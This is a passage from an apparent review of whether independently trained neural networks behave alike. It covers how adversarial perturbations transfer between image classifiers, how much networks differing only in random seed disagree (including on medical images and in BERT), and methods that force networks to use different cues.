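Results like these could suggest that transfer is inevitable. Tramèr and colleagues stated this as a hypothesis: if two models are accurate and both are vulnerable, perturbations made against one will fool the other. They proved a version of it for simple kinds of model. Under certain conditions on the data, shifting an input along the difference between the two class averages fools every accurate linear classifier, and it can fool more complex models as well. The shift depends only on the data, so it is the same whatever the model. (The measurements by Szegedy and colleagues contain a hint of this. Perturbations made against a linear classifier with a very strong weight penalty, which pushes its weights towards the class averages, caused 47 to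 48% errors on the two networks with hidden layers. They were also more than twice as large as the others, which must account for some of the effect.)

The hypothesis is false in general. Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST so that perturbations no longer transferred between a linear and a quadratic model, although both were still vulnerable. An example with three inputs shows how this can happen. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let x₁ = 0.1y. Let x₂ be 0.1 or −0.1 at random, and let x₃ = y · x₂. Neither x₂ nor x₃ predicts the label alone, but their product is always 0.01y. A linear classifier can only use x₁, while a quadratic classifier can ignore x₁ and use the product x₂x₃. Both are always right on unperturbed inputs. A change of 0.2 is enough to reverse the sign of any one input. Reversing x₁ fools only the linear classifier, and reversing x₂ fools only the quadratic one.

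Both cues in this example are patterns in the data that Ilyas and colleagues would call non-robust features. So if a perturbation fails to fool a second network, that doesn't show that the first network's weak point came from an accident of training. The data may contain several fragile cues, and the type of model can determine which one a classifier uses.

### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if the network must give one particular wrong label. Two networks can both mislabel a perturbed picture of a dog for unrelated reasons, but if a perturbation made to get the label "bus" from one network also gets it from the other, both have probably responded to the same pattern.

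*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested five convolutional networks on 100 ImageNet photographs that all five classified correctly. Untargeted perturbations made against one network fooled another in 61 to 95% of cases. Three of the networks were ResNets of different depths, but perturbations transferred no better between them than from VGG-16, an older design. Targeted perturbations made against a single network almost never produced the chosen label on another.

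The untargeted figures depend on large perturbations. The typical change was about 23 of 255 brightness steps, nearly three times the maximum usually allowed on CIFAR-10. Changes of less than 2 steps could fool the network under attack, but they transferred poorly to other networks.

Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular. Perturbations may still transfer at high rates because they are larger than the minimum needed to fool the first network. Suppose two networks are roughly linear around an image, their boundaries are equally far away, and their gradients have a cosine of 0.1. A step along one network's gradient then makes a tenth as much progress towards the other's boundary, so a perturbation ten times the minimum crosses both. A cosine of 0.1 would also be a strong sign that the gradients have something in common, even though they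 would look unrelated on a plot. Two random directions in the space of 224 × 224 colour images typically have a cosine of about 0.003.

Networks can share weak points specific to a target label, despite the failure of targeted attacks made for a single network. When Liu and colleagues searched for perturbations that fooled several networks at once, a large proportion produced the chosen label on a network that was not part of the search. Some also worked on a commercial image classifier whose training data, architecture and list of labels were unknown to the researchers. Nakkiran instead searched for perturbations that fool only one network.

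Later measurements with smaller budgets found much less transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested the perturbations on a newer convolutional network and two transformers, none of them adversarially trained. The table shows averages over these three networks for PGD and for OPS, the most successful of the six attacks they tested that were designed to transfer.

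| Attack | Any wrong label, 16/255 | Any wrong label, 4/255 | Chosen label, 16/255 | Chosen label, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues argue that tests at 16/255, a common budget in research on transfer, overstate how much networks have in common, because a change of that size may simply damage the picture. Damage can't fully explain the transfer, because PGD had the same budget and transferred to only 6.2% of images, so a large change must also have a suitable direction. But the fall from 71.9% to 14.3% at the smaller budget shows that most of the shared weak points lie well outside that budget.

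### Seed, architecture and training data

The budget and the attack have to stay fixed if a transfer rate is to reveal how much two networks have in common. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, turned transfer into a measure of similarity on this basis. For networks A and B, they take the images that both classify correctly, perturb each image once against A and once against B, and count how often the other network errs. The similarity is

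log(100 × the average of the two error rates)

They used PGD with a budget of 8/255 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and compared 69 architectures with accuracies between 79% and 83%. They also retrained two of the architectures, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-S, in several ways. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, their average scores correspond to these transfer rates:

| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
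|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method, such as the image alterations or the use of labels | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |
| Architecture (all 69 networks) | 2.73 (15%) | 2.73 (15%) |

About two-thirds of the perturbations still fool a network trained with a different seed, somewhat more than Nakkiran measured for PGD on CIFAR-10 with the same budget. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that the seed determines most weak points. The results also count against the idea that the data alone determine them, because all 69 networks learned from the same photographs but only about 15% of perturbations transfer from one to another. An intermediate view fits best, in which the data and the way a network processes them together determine the weak points.

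Of the architectural differences, the basic type of network had the largest effect on similarity, followed by details such as the design of the first layer. Switching to a more efficient kind of convolution made little difference. The comparison of architectures also includes differences in seed and training method, so the 15% isn't due to architecture alone.

Averages can hide large differences between attacks. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*, Shu, Xi and Kamhoua trained ten small convolutional networks on MNIST that differed only in seed, then attacked one of them with six methods. They report detailed results for a single picture of the digit 1. Perturbations from three of the methods, including the fast gradient sign method, fooled none of the other nine networks. Those from two other methods fooled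 each of the nine between 62% and 100% of the time. According to the reported distances, one of these two methods made changes less than half as large as the fast gradient sign method did, so size doesn't explain the difference. One image is very little evidence for a rate, but it shows that the same ten networks can appear nearly identical or completely independent, depending on the attack.

In a larger experiment, the shared factor that raised transfer most depended on the attack. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 networks to tell real faces from manipulated ones, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (earlier training on another task, here recognizing objects or faces) and five sets of manipulated images. They used a version of AutoAttack and CW-EOT, which searches for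 perturbations that still work when the image is slightly rotated, shifted, resized or made noisy. The perturbation budget was 8/255. The table shows how many percentage points higher the transfer rate was when two networks shared a factor, with the other factors held fixed.

| Factor in common | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
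| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The architecture matters most under AutoAttack and the training images hardly matter, but under CW-EOT the training images matter more than the architecture. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different kinds of similarity between networks. A CW-EOT perturbation has to survive rotation and noise, so it can't depend on a precise arrangement of pixels and may rely more on broad patterns that many networks learn from the same pictures. They did not examine gradients or internal features to check this. A network can apparently also inherit weak points from pretraining data unrelated to its final task, which makes it harder to tell where those weak points come from.

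Mean transfer between two detectors was low, at 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT. But when Mamede and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if a perturbation made against any of the other 59 detectors worked, the AutoAttack figure rose to 91.90%. The figure would have stayed near 7% if all the source detectors' perturbations worked on the same images, and would have reached about 99% if each source's perturbations worked on an independent 7.21% of images. The result is much closer to independence, so the source detectors whose perturbations work vary from image to image.

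Even without source networks that shared the target's architecture or all of its manipulated training images, the best perturbation from either attack succeeded on 64.48% of images. To reach this rate, an attacker would have to know which source to use for each image, so it is an upper limit rather than a typical rate. Mamede and colleagues trained only one network for each combination, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the seed from other effects.

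### Transfer between adversarially trained networks

If adversarial training stops networks from relying on fragile cues, as Ilyas and colleagues suggest, it should also make networks more alike, because they would have fewer cues left to use. A perturbation that fools one robust network should then often fool another.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found this pattern on ImageNet. They compared adversarially trained and ordinary versions of 36 architectures. To test transfer, they perturbed 2,000 photographs against both versions of four small architectures. They then measured the accuracy of both versions of eight larger architectures on these photographs, with lower accuracy meaning more transfer.

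| Perturbations made against | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained networks | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary networks | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Perturbations from adversarially trained networks were more effective against both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues also examined which pixels influenced a network's answer. In a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on the texture of the feathers and parts of the background. They conclude that adversarial training makes networks depend on the same meaningful parts of an image, and that perturbing those parts fools many of these networks.

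The 13.16% figure overstates the danger. The networks had trained against perturbations of at most 2/255, but the test used 16/255. At 5/255, a direct attack reduced one of the larger targets from 68.31% accuracy to 7.79%, so none of these networks was robust at the size tested. Adversarially trained networks also make more mistakes on ordinary images, which accounts for part of the low accuracy. But perturbations from ordinary networks left the same targets at 48.09%, and neither problem explains that difference, so the source of the perturbation mattered too.

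Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a budget of 4/255, using only images that every network classified correctly. Among four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with different architectures, PGD perturbations transferred 5.8% of the time. Direct attacks on these networks succeeded only 14 to 42% of the time, so it is fairer to divide each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the target. Transferred perturbations were then about 18% as effective as direct ones on average, compared with about 3% between ordinary networks, which direct attacks nearly always fool. Adversarially trained networks therefore have far fewer weak points than ordinary networks, but share a larger fraction of them.

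Wang and colleagues mapped those weak points by marking each colour value in an image as +1 if the loss rose noticeably when the value increased, −1 if it fell noticeably, and 0 if it hardly changed. They then computed the cosine similarity between the maps of two networks. It was close to zero for two ordinary networks and for an ordinary and an adversarially trained one, but clearly positive for two adversarially trained ones, whose sensitive areas were concentrated on the main object. Perturbations rarely transferred between an ordinary and an adversarially trained network even when both were ResNet-50s. Those made against the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one in 0.4% of cases, and the reverse rate was 5.6%.

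They saw a similar contrast in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an openly available vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. They kept its language part and changed only the image encoder, the network that turns a picture into vectors. Perturbations made against the ordinary encoder, CLIP, turned a correct answer into a wrong one in at most 0.6% of cases when the model used an adversarially trained encoder. When perturbations were made against one of three adversarially trained encoders and tested on another, the rate was 6.0 to 11.8%, compared with 12.8 to 13.8% when they were tested on the encoder they were made against. All three encoders are versions of CLIP with further training, so their similarity may come partly from this common starting point.

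Transfer was highest between purifiers, which clean an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. Perturbations made with one purifier in place succeeded on 80.4% of images on average across eight other purifiers and the classifier with no purifier. Every system used the same ResNet-50 classifier, which makes this a much easier test of transfer than one between separate networks. Wang and colleagues reply that sharing a classifier isn't sufficient for high transfer. When they made the perturbations with a simple blurring filter instead, success against the stronger purifiers was often below 10%.

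### Same function, different representations

All of these experiments change the input. An attack can also change a network's internal representation (the outputs of a hidden layer). Such an attack may not transfer even between two networks that compute exactly the same function.

The two-neuron networks used earlier to illustrate weight symmetries make this easy to check:

f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x − 1) + 0.5 · ReLU(−x + 4)

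g(x) = 0.5 · ReLU(−x + 4) + 0.3 · ReLU(20x − 10)

Because f and g compute the same function, every attack on the input transfers. But at x = 2, the hidden layer of f contains (3, 2) and that of g contains (2, 30). Adding (−3, 0) to the hidden layer lowers f's output from 10 to 1, but lowers g's only from 10 to 8.5. To lower g's output to 1, an attacker would have to add (0, −30) instead, because g's neurons are swapped and scaled differently.

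Two networks compute the same function if the hidden vector of the second is always Q times that of the first, where Q is an invertible matrix, and the later layers of the second undo Q. A change δ to the first network's hidden vector then corresponds to a change Qδ in the second's. An attacker who doesn't know Q and adds δ to both will usually fail to fool the second network. If Q is a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the cosine between δ and Qδ is typically about 0.04, so δ has almost no component in the direction that harms the second network. Input attacks avoid this problem because both networks receive the same pixels in the same order.

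Transfer of perturbations between networks is limited evidence about what the networks compute, and no evidence about how they compute it. Two networks with the same function would share every perturbation, even the smallest. Real networks with different seeds don't come close to this. About a third of PGD perturbations fail to transfer at 8/255, and perturbations designed to fool only one network almost never transfer. But a high transfer rate doesn't require the same function, only that the attack pushes images across both networks' decision boundaries. For example, suppose two linear classifiers predict by the sign of their score, with weights (1, 10, 0) and (1, 10, 10). At the point (1, 0, 0), lowering the middle input by 0.2 fools both, while lowering the last input by 0.2 fools only the second.

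How well perturbations transfer between two networks also only weakly predicts whether the networks make the same mistakes on ordinary images. Hwang and colleagues paired their 69 networks in every possible way, combined each pair's scores, and measured how much the error rate fell. Networks with different mistakes can correct each other, so a large fall suggests that their mistakes differ. The error rate tended to fall more for pairs with less transfer, but the correlation was only −0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation between pairs.

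## Whether networks of equal accuracy behave alike

Transfer rates provide little information about inputs that nobody has attacked, so researchers have to compare the networks' answers on those inputs directly. If the data determine what a network learns, networks that differ only in random seed should give nearly the same answers, even on unfamiliar pictures. Their answers should differ if the seed matters, probably most on inputs unlike the training data, because the loss was never computed on such inputs.

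### Fifty networks with one test score

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in random seed, then gave them two stress tests. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet test pictures with artificial damage such as pixelation, here at the strongest level. ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar kinds of object in unusual settings. The researchers also tested 30 versions of BiT, a larger network trained first on a huge image collection and then fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet with different seeds. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across seeds in percentage points.

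| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The standard deviation of accuracy on pixelated images was 2.4 points, which means the best of 50 networks would typically be about 11 points ahead of the worst. Chance can't explain this much variation. The test has 50,000 pictures, so if the networks differed only in which pictures they happened to get wrong, the standard deviation would be about 0.2 points. The seed therefore changed how accurately a network classifies pixelated images. A developer could not have identified the better networks from their ordinary test scores, because the correlation between accuracy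 on ordinary and damaged pictures was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The extra training data made BiT more accurate on every test, but its accuracy still varied with the seed, especially when the contrast was changed. Changing the brightness lowered the accuracy of both networks by about 15 points, but the drop was nearly the same for every seed. The spread on ObjectNet looks small, but it was larger than the spread D'Amour and colleagues got by shuffling errors at random between the networks. On ordinary ImageNet, the spread was about what shuffling would produce.

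They also counted how often two networks gave the same picture different labels. Pairs of ResNet-50s disagreed on 16.0% of all ImageNet pictures, 24.5% of ImageNet pictures from the 113 classes it shares with ObjectNet, and 50.9% of ObjectNet pictures. For BiT, the rates were 6.4% on ImageNet and 25.3% on ObjectNet. How surprising these rates are depends on how many mistakes the networks make.

### Ways to count disagreement

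Pairwise disagreement is the share of inputs to which two models give different labels. For more than two models, one can average it over all pairs. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two other measures. Both compare a baseline model, the one a developer would deploy, with every model of the same class whose error rate is at most ε higher.

- **Ambiguity** is the share of inputs on which at least one of these models disagrees with the baseline.
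- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of inputs on which any single one of them disagrees with the baseline.

Suppose three models each answer ten yes-or-no questions and get eight right:

| Model | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Inputs 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (baseline) | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| B | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |
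| C | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |

A and B disagree on inputs 1 and 3, or 20% of the inputs. A and C disagree on four inputs (40%), as do B and C, so the average disagreement over the three pairs is 33%. The discrepancy is 40%, because replacing A with C would change four answers. The ambiguity is 50%, because at least one of B and C differs from A on each of the first five inputs.

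When there are only two labels, two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong. If the baseline has error rate R, the discrepancy is therefore at most 2R + ε. In the example, R is 20% and ε is zero, and the discrepancy reaches the limit of 40%. Ambiguity can exceed this limit because different models can differ from the baseline on different points. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 data points and four linear classifiers, each right on 75 points. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, but no point gets the same answer from all four, so the ambiguity is 100%.

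They also computed the measures for real data on whether defendants would reoffend. One linear classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best one predicted a different outcome for over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%. These figures are worst cases, because the program searched for the classifiers that disagreed most with the baseline, and ordinary training might never produce them. Measurements on a sample of networks trained with different seeds may instead understate the disagreement, since the sample may miss the networks that disagree most.

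### How much disagreement is unsurprising

Two networks that each misclassify 5% of images can disagree on between 0% and 10% of the images, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Nakkiran and Bansal observed in 2020 that when the networks learned from separate training sets, they disagreed on close to 5%. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found nearly the same result when the networks shared a training set and differed only in random seed.

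Expected disagreement provably equals expected error if the networks are calibrated as a group. A very large group of networks trained with different seeds is calibrated if labels that receive, say, 70% of the networks' votes are correct 70% of the time.

Suppose 70% of the networks label a picture "cat" and 30% label it "dog". Two networks picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the group is calibrated, such pictures show cats 70% of the time and dogs 30% of the time. A randomly chosen network is then also wrong with probability 0.42, because it answers "dog" for a cat with probability 0.3 × 0.7 and "cat" for a dog with probability 0.7 × 0.3.

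The general argument has the same form. Let qₖ(x) be the share of networks that give input x the label k, and let y be the correct label. Then

expected disagreement = average of 1 − Σₖ qₖ(x)²

expected error = average of 1 − q_y(x)

Calibration means that label k is correct with probability qₖ, so the correct label behaves like the vote of one more network. The average of q_y therefore equals the average of Σₖ qₖ².

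In experiments with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the error rate was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement between networks that differed only in their starting weights or the order of their training data. It was between 0.9 and 1 times the disagreement when the networks learned from separate halves of the training set. Relative to the error rate, networks trained on entirely different images therefore disagreed only moderately more than networks trained on the same images with different seeds.

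The ResNet-50s' disagreement rose from 16% on ImageNet to 51% on ObjectNet, while their error rate rose from 24.1% to 74.1%. Disagreement was therefore 0.66 times the error rate on ImageNet and 0.69 times on ObjectNet. Because it rose nearly in proportion to error, the increase doesn't show that the networks process unfamiliar pictures in especially different ways. The variation in accuracy on pixelated images is better evidence of underspecification, because disagreement of the ordinary kind would leave the networks with nearly equal scores.

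The same figures show that the networks share many mistakes. If two networks each get 24.1% of pictures wrong but disagree on only 16.0%, they must give the same wrong label to at least 8% of all pictures, or a third of each network's errors. These mistakes persist when the seed changes, so they must come from the data or from parts of the training that every run shares.

Disagreement can be measured without labels, so it is an attractive estimate of error on new data. But Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when a developer most needs the estimate. Checking calibration on a new data set requires the labels that the method was meant to avoid. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture, such as photographs, and tested them on another. For networks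 pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement approximately equalled error for most pairs of styles, but not when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on sketches, or the reverse.

### Medical images

Average disagreement can hide large consequences for one person. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a network ten times to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina, changing only the starting weights for the fine-tuning. They tested all ten networks on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more between networks on the new camera than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of pictures from that camera (287, compared with 3,712) did not easily explain the difference. Two of the networks were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras but clearly differed on the new one. With that camera,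 the same predicted risk would correspond to a different actual risk depending on which of the two networks a clinic had installed.

A similar test on a network that classifies skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Across ten seeds, accuracy on one of the four skin types examined varied more than chance would suggest (p = 0.03). Four independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about one time in nine. D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

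Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, studied the problem on a larger scale. They trained 50 networks for each combination of five kinds of medical image and four architectures. All 50 started from the same pretrained weights, except in the last layer, which started with random weights. Everything else, including the hardware, stayed the same.

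Lockfisch and colleagues called a prediction stable if all 50 networks agreed on it. Predictions were unstable for only 1.2% of blood cell images classified with ConvNeXt, but for 50% of breast ultrasound images classified with EfficientNetB2. The ultrasound results are an extreme case, because the dataset has only 546 training images and 156 test images. The criterion is also strict. A prediction counts as unstable even if only one network out of 50 differs from the rest, in which case two networks picked at random would disagree only 4% of the time.

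The claim that the networks were equally valid is questionable. Lockfisch and colleagues treated two networks as equivalent if the confidence intervals for their accuracies overlapped, and by this standard all but two of the 1,000 networks matched the best in their group. But the standard is very lenient when there are only 156 test images. The best ResNet-50 misclassified 9.6% of the ultrasound test images, and a network would have had to misclassify about 22% to count as worse.

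The researchers also used McNemar's test, which compares two networks on the same images and can detect smaller differences. For ConvNeXt on abdominal CT scans, only 12% of the other networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best one on the test set, so some of the disagreement came from less accurate networks. But the best of 50 networks probably leads partly by luck. When the researchers instead used the network from their original search for training settings as the reference, 67% of the others were indistinguishable from it.

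More accurate networks also gave more stable predictions, as the link between disagreement and error would suggest. Lockfisch and colleagues switched from an EfficientNet with 5.3 million weights to one with 19.5 million. On retinal scans, average accuracy rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images with stable predictions rose by 9.9 percentage points. When accuracy hardly changed, the overall share of stable predictions hardly changed either, though some images went from stable to unstable or the reverse. Stable predictions can still be wrong, and on chest X-rays the networks agreed on the wrong answer for a noticeable group of images.

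### Sources of disagreement

A random seed usually controls several sources of randomness. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three of them: the starting weights, the order of the data, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. For each setting, they trained 100 networks that differed in one of these, and another 100 that differed in all three.

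On three data sets of numerical measurements, such as acoustic features of spoken letters, varying only the starting weights produced about as much ambiguity as varying everything. Dropout and the order of the data produced less, even though they left more networks close to the best accuracy. The number of near-optimal networks therefore does not reliably indicate how much they disagree.

The source of randomness made little difference on images. Ambiguity reached up to about 50% for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and stayed below 20% for those trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. Jiang and colleagues also found different sources almost equally effective in their image experiments. Apicella and colleagues used fully connected networks for the measurements and convolutional ones for the images, so they can't tell whether the type of data or the architecture explains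 why the source mattered less on images.

An ambiguity of 50% is much higher than the disagreement between two typical networks, because it counts every image on which at least two out of as many as 100 networks disagree. These CIFAR-10 networks misclassified about 14% of test images, so two of them should disagree on roughly 14% or somewhat less.

Networks can also give the same answer while relying on different parts of the input. Apicella and colleagues used four methods to score how strongly each input value influenced a prediction, then compared the highest-scoring values between pairs of networks that had given the same label. On the numerical data, networks with different starting weights shared fewer of these values than networks that differed only in data order or dropout. The contrast was again weaker on images. These scores depend on the method used, so they are only indirect evidence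 of how a network reaches its answer.

Developers' choices before training can also have a large effect. Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026), in *Data as a Lever*, predicted people's incomes from records with missing values. Predictive multiplicity ranged from 14% to 24%, depending on how they filled in the missing values.

They also proved that, under certain conditions, making the data harder to classify can reduce multiplicity. Suppose a model counts as good if it makes at most ten errors on 100 training examples. If a developer replaces an example that all the good models get right with one that they all get wrong, the models that had made exactly ten errors now make eleven and no longer count as good. The set of good models shrinks, so ambiguity cannot rise. This holds only when the standard for a good model is fixed in advance. In research that compares different tasks and adjusts the standard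 to each, harder tasks generally have more multiplicity.

### Language models trained with different seeds

D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, five times on the same text with different seeds. For each of several tasks, they then fine-tuned each of the five versions 20 times, which gave 100 models per task.

One task was to identify whom a pronoun referred to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. The stress test used sentences in which the pronoun could refer to a person named by profession or to someone else, and the wording made the correct answer clear. A model that relies on stereotypes will link "she" more readily to "nurse" than to "mechanic". The researchers measured how closely each model's tendency to link "she" to a profession followed the actual share of women in that profession. The correlation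 ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, about as wide a range as earlier work had found among different types of model (0.31 to 0.55).

On a second task, judging how similar two sentences are, the same kind of correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On both tasks the correlation was almost unrelated to test performance, so a model could be accurate without strong stereotypes. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained version tended to resemble one another, especially on the pronoun task. Part of the variation therefore came from the pretraining seed, which most developers who use a published model can't change.

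The five pretrained versions also differed on StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes in language models. Their overall scores spanned 3.35 points, a wider range than that of the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, even though those six differed in size, architecture and training data. A difference between two models' scores on such a test can therefore be due more to their seeds than to their designs.

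The results were similar when the models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on one standard test ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%, but it varied much more on most stress tests, such as sentences with spelling errors or misleading word overlap. A model's score on one stress test also did little to predict its score on another, unless both tested for the same weakness. The seed seems to affect many separate behaviors rather than making a model better or worse overall.

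BERT is small by current standards. Pretraining a large model several times to compare seeds is expensive, but repeating only the fine-tuning is much cheaper. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, fine-tuned large language models to classify numerical records, and found that fewer errors went unnoticed when they combined several equally accurate models than when they used a single one. This is indirect evidence that the models disagreed, since combining identical models would bring no benefit.

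### Inputs made to separate models

An ordinary test set can miss differences between models because nobody chose its images to reveal them. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) instead constructed images for this purpose, adjusting the pixels of each image until two networks confidently gave it different labels. At least one of the two labels must then differ from a human observer's. For the two-weight classifiers A and B, the point (1, −0.2) is a controversial stimulus because A gives it a score of 1 and B a score of −1.

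Golan and colleagues showed such images to people to find out which models came closest to human judgement. Models that learn what the images of each class look like did better than networks that only learn to assign labels, but none fully matched people's answers. The models differed in design and training as well as in seed, so the experiment doesn't show how much two training runs of one network differ. Nakkiran's attack fooled one network but not ten others of the same design with different seeds, so the images it produced are close to controversial stimuli.

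Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) took the opposite approach in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A metamer of an image is a different image that a network treats as the same. To make one, they started from noise and adjusted it until a chosen layer responded nearly as it did to the original image. Classifier A ignores x₂, so (1, −5) is a metamer of (1, 0) for A, but B gives (1, −5) a score of −49 and (1, 0) a score of 1.

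People often could not recognise metamers made from a network's late layers. Other networks tended to fail on the same metamers that people did. If all networks had learned to ignore the same things, other networks would have recognised these images. Each network therefore ignores some differences that others notice, although all of them classify natural images well. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the network did.

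### Cues that ordinary training ignores

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained networks while forcing them to differ. Each image combined four tiles: a handwritten digit from MNIST, a house number from SVHN, a piece of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and a vehicle from CIFAR-10. Each tile showed one of two classes, and in the training images all four matched the label, so a network could reach full accuracy by using any one of them. In each of four test sets, only one tile still matched the label, so a network's accuracy on these sets showed which tile it used.

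An ordinary network used only a few pixels of the MNIST digit and did no better than chance when the digit was uninformative. To find networks that used the other tiles, Teney and colleagues trained several at once and added a penalty for each pair:

cos²(∇ₓf₁(x), ∇ₓf₂(x))

The penalty is zero when the gradients of the two networks' outputs are perpendicular. Small changes that strongly affect one network then have little effect on the other.

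With this penalty alone, the networks satisfied it by relying on different isolated pixels, and even with 32 networks, none learned to use the other tiles. Perpendicular gradients don't guarantee different behaviour on realistic images. For example, A and B have gradients about 84 degrees apart, yet they give the same answer to every point on the horizontal axis. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which discourages a network from responding to changes that don't occur in natural data. With both penalties, training eight networks was enough to get some that used the other tiles. The table shows the accuracy of the best network on each test set.

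| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8% | 50% | about 50% | 50% |
| Eight networks with both penalties | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| The same networks after fine-tuning | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Trained on images where only this tile is informative | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

The data allowed at least four different solutions, but ordinary training found only one. MNIST digits are much easier to tell apart than the other tiles, and neural networks tend to use the simplest cue. Someone who retrained the network with new random seeds could easily conclude that the data determine the solution, when it depends on the training method.

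Teney and colleagues found something similar with networks that classify microscope images of tissue as tumour or normal. Earlier work had trained complete networks with ten different seeds, and their accuracy on images from new hospitals varied widely. Teney and colleagues took the internal features of one of these networks and retrained only a linear classifier on top. With ordinary training, accuracy on the new hospitals was 68.4% and hardly changed with the seed. The best of 12 classifiers trained under both constraints reached 81.6%. Accuracy on images from the original hospitals did not show which classifier would do best elsewhere, so they needed labelled images from the new hospitals to choose it.

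### Decision regions that repeat

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) compared how networks label points that lie between images. Three training images define a plane in the space of all possible images, and most points near them on that plane are blends of the three. The researchers coloured each point by the label a network gave it, and measured the share of points on which two networks agreed.

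Networks with the same architecture but different seeds produced very similar maps, especially when the networks were wide, while different architectures produced visibly different maps. Hwang and colleagues' transfer rates follow the same pattern, since changing the seed affected them less than changing the architecture. The similarity extends well beyond the training images, so a finite training set and a fixed training method constrain a network much more than the number of possible weight settings would suggest.

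These maps are compatible with the large differences between seeds on pixelated images. A plane through three photographs covers only two of the thousands of directions in which an image can change, and pixelating a photograph generally moves it off the plane. Two networks can therefore agree almost everywhere on such a plane and still respond differently to a kind of damage that was absent from their training images.

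## Whether independently trained networks represent inputs alike

Two networks can be vulnerable to the same adversarial perturbations and give similar answers while processing images quite differently. Researchers therefore also compare the networks' internal representations, the outputs of a hidden layer. If the data determine what a network learns, networks trained with different random seeds should arrange the same inputs in the same way.

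Most researchers compare two independently trained networks by how the inputs lie relative to one another in each network's representation, which works even across architectures. Comparing the networks neuron by neuron doesn't work, because the fifth neuron in one has no particular counterpart in the other. Aligning the weights is one solution, but it requires matching layers.

### Two measures of similarity

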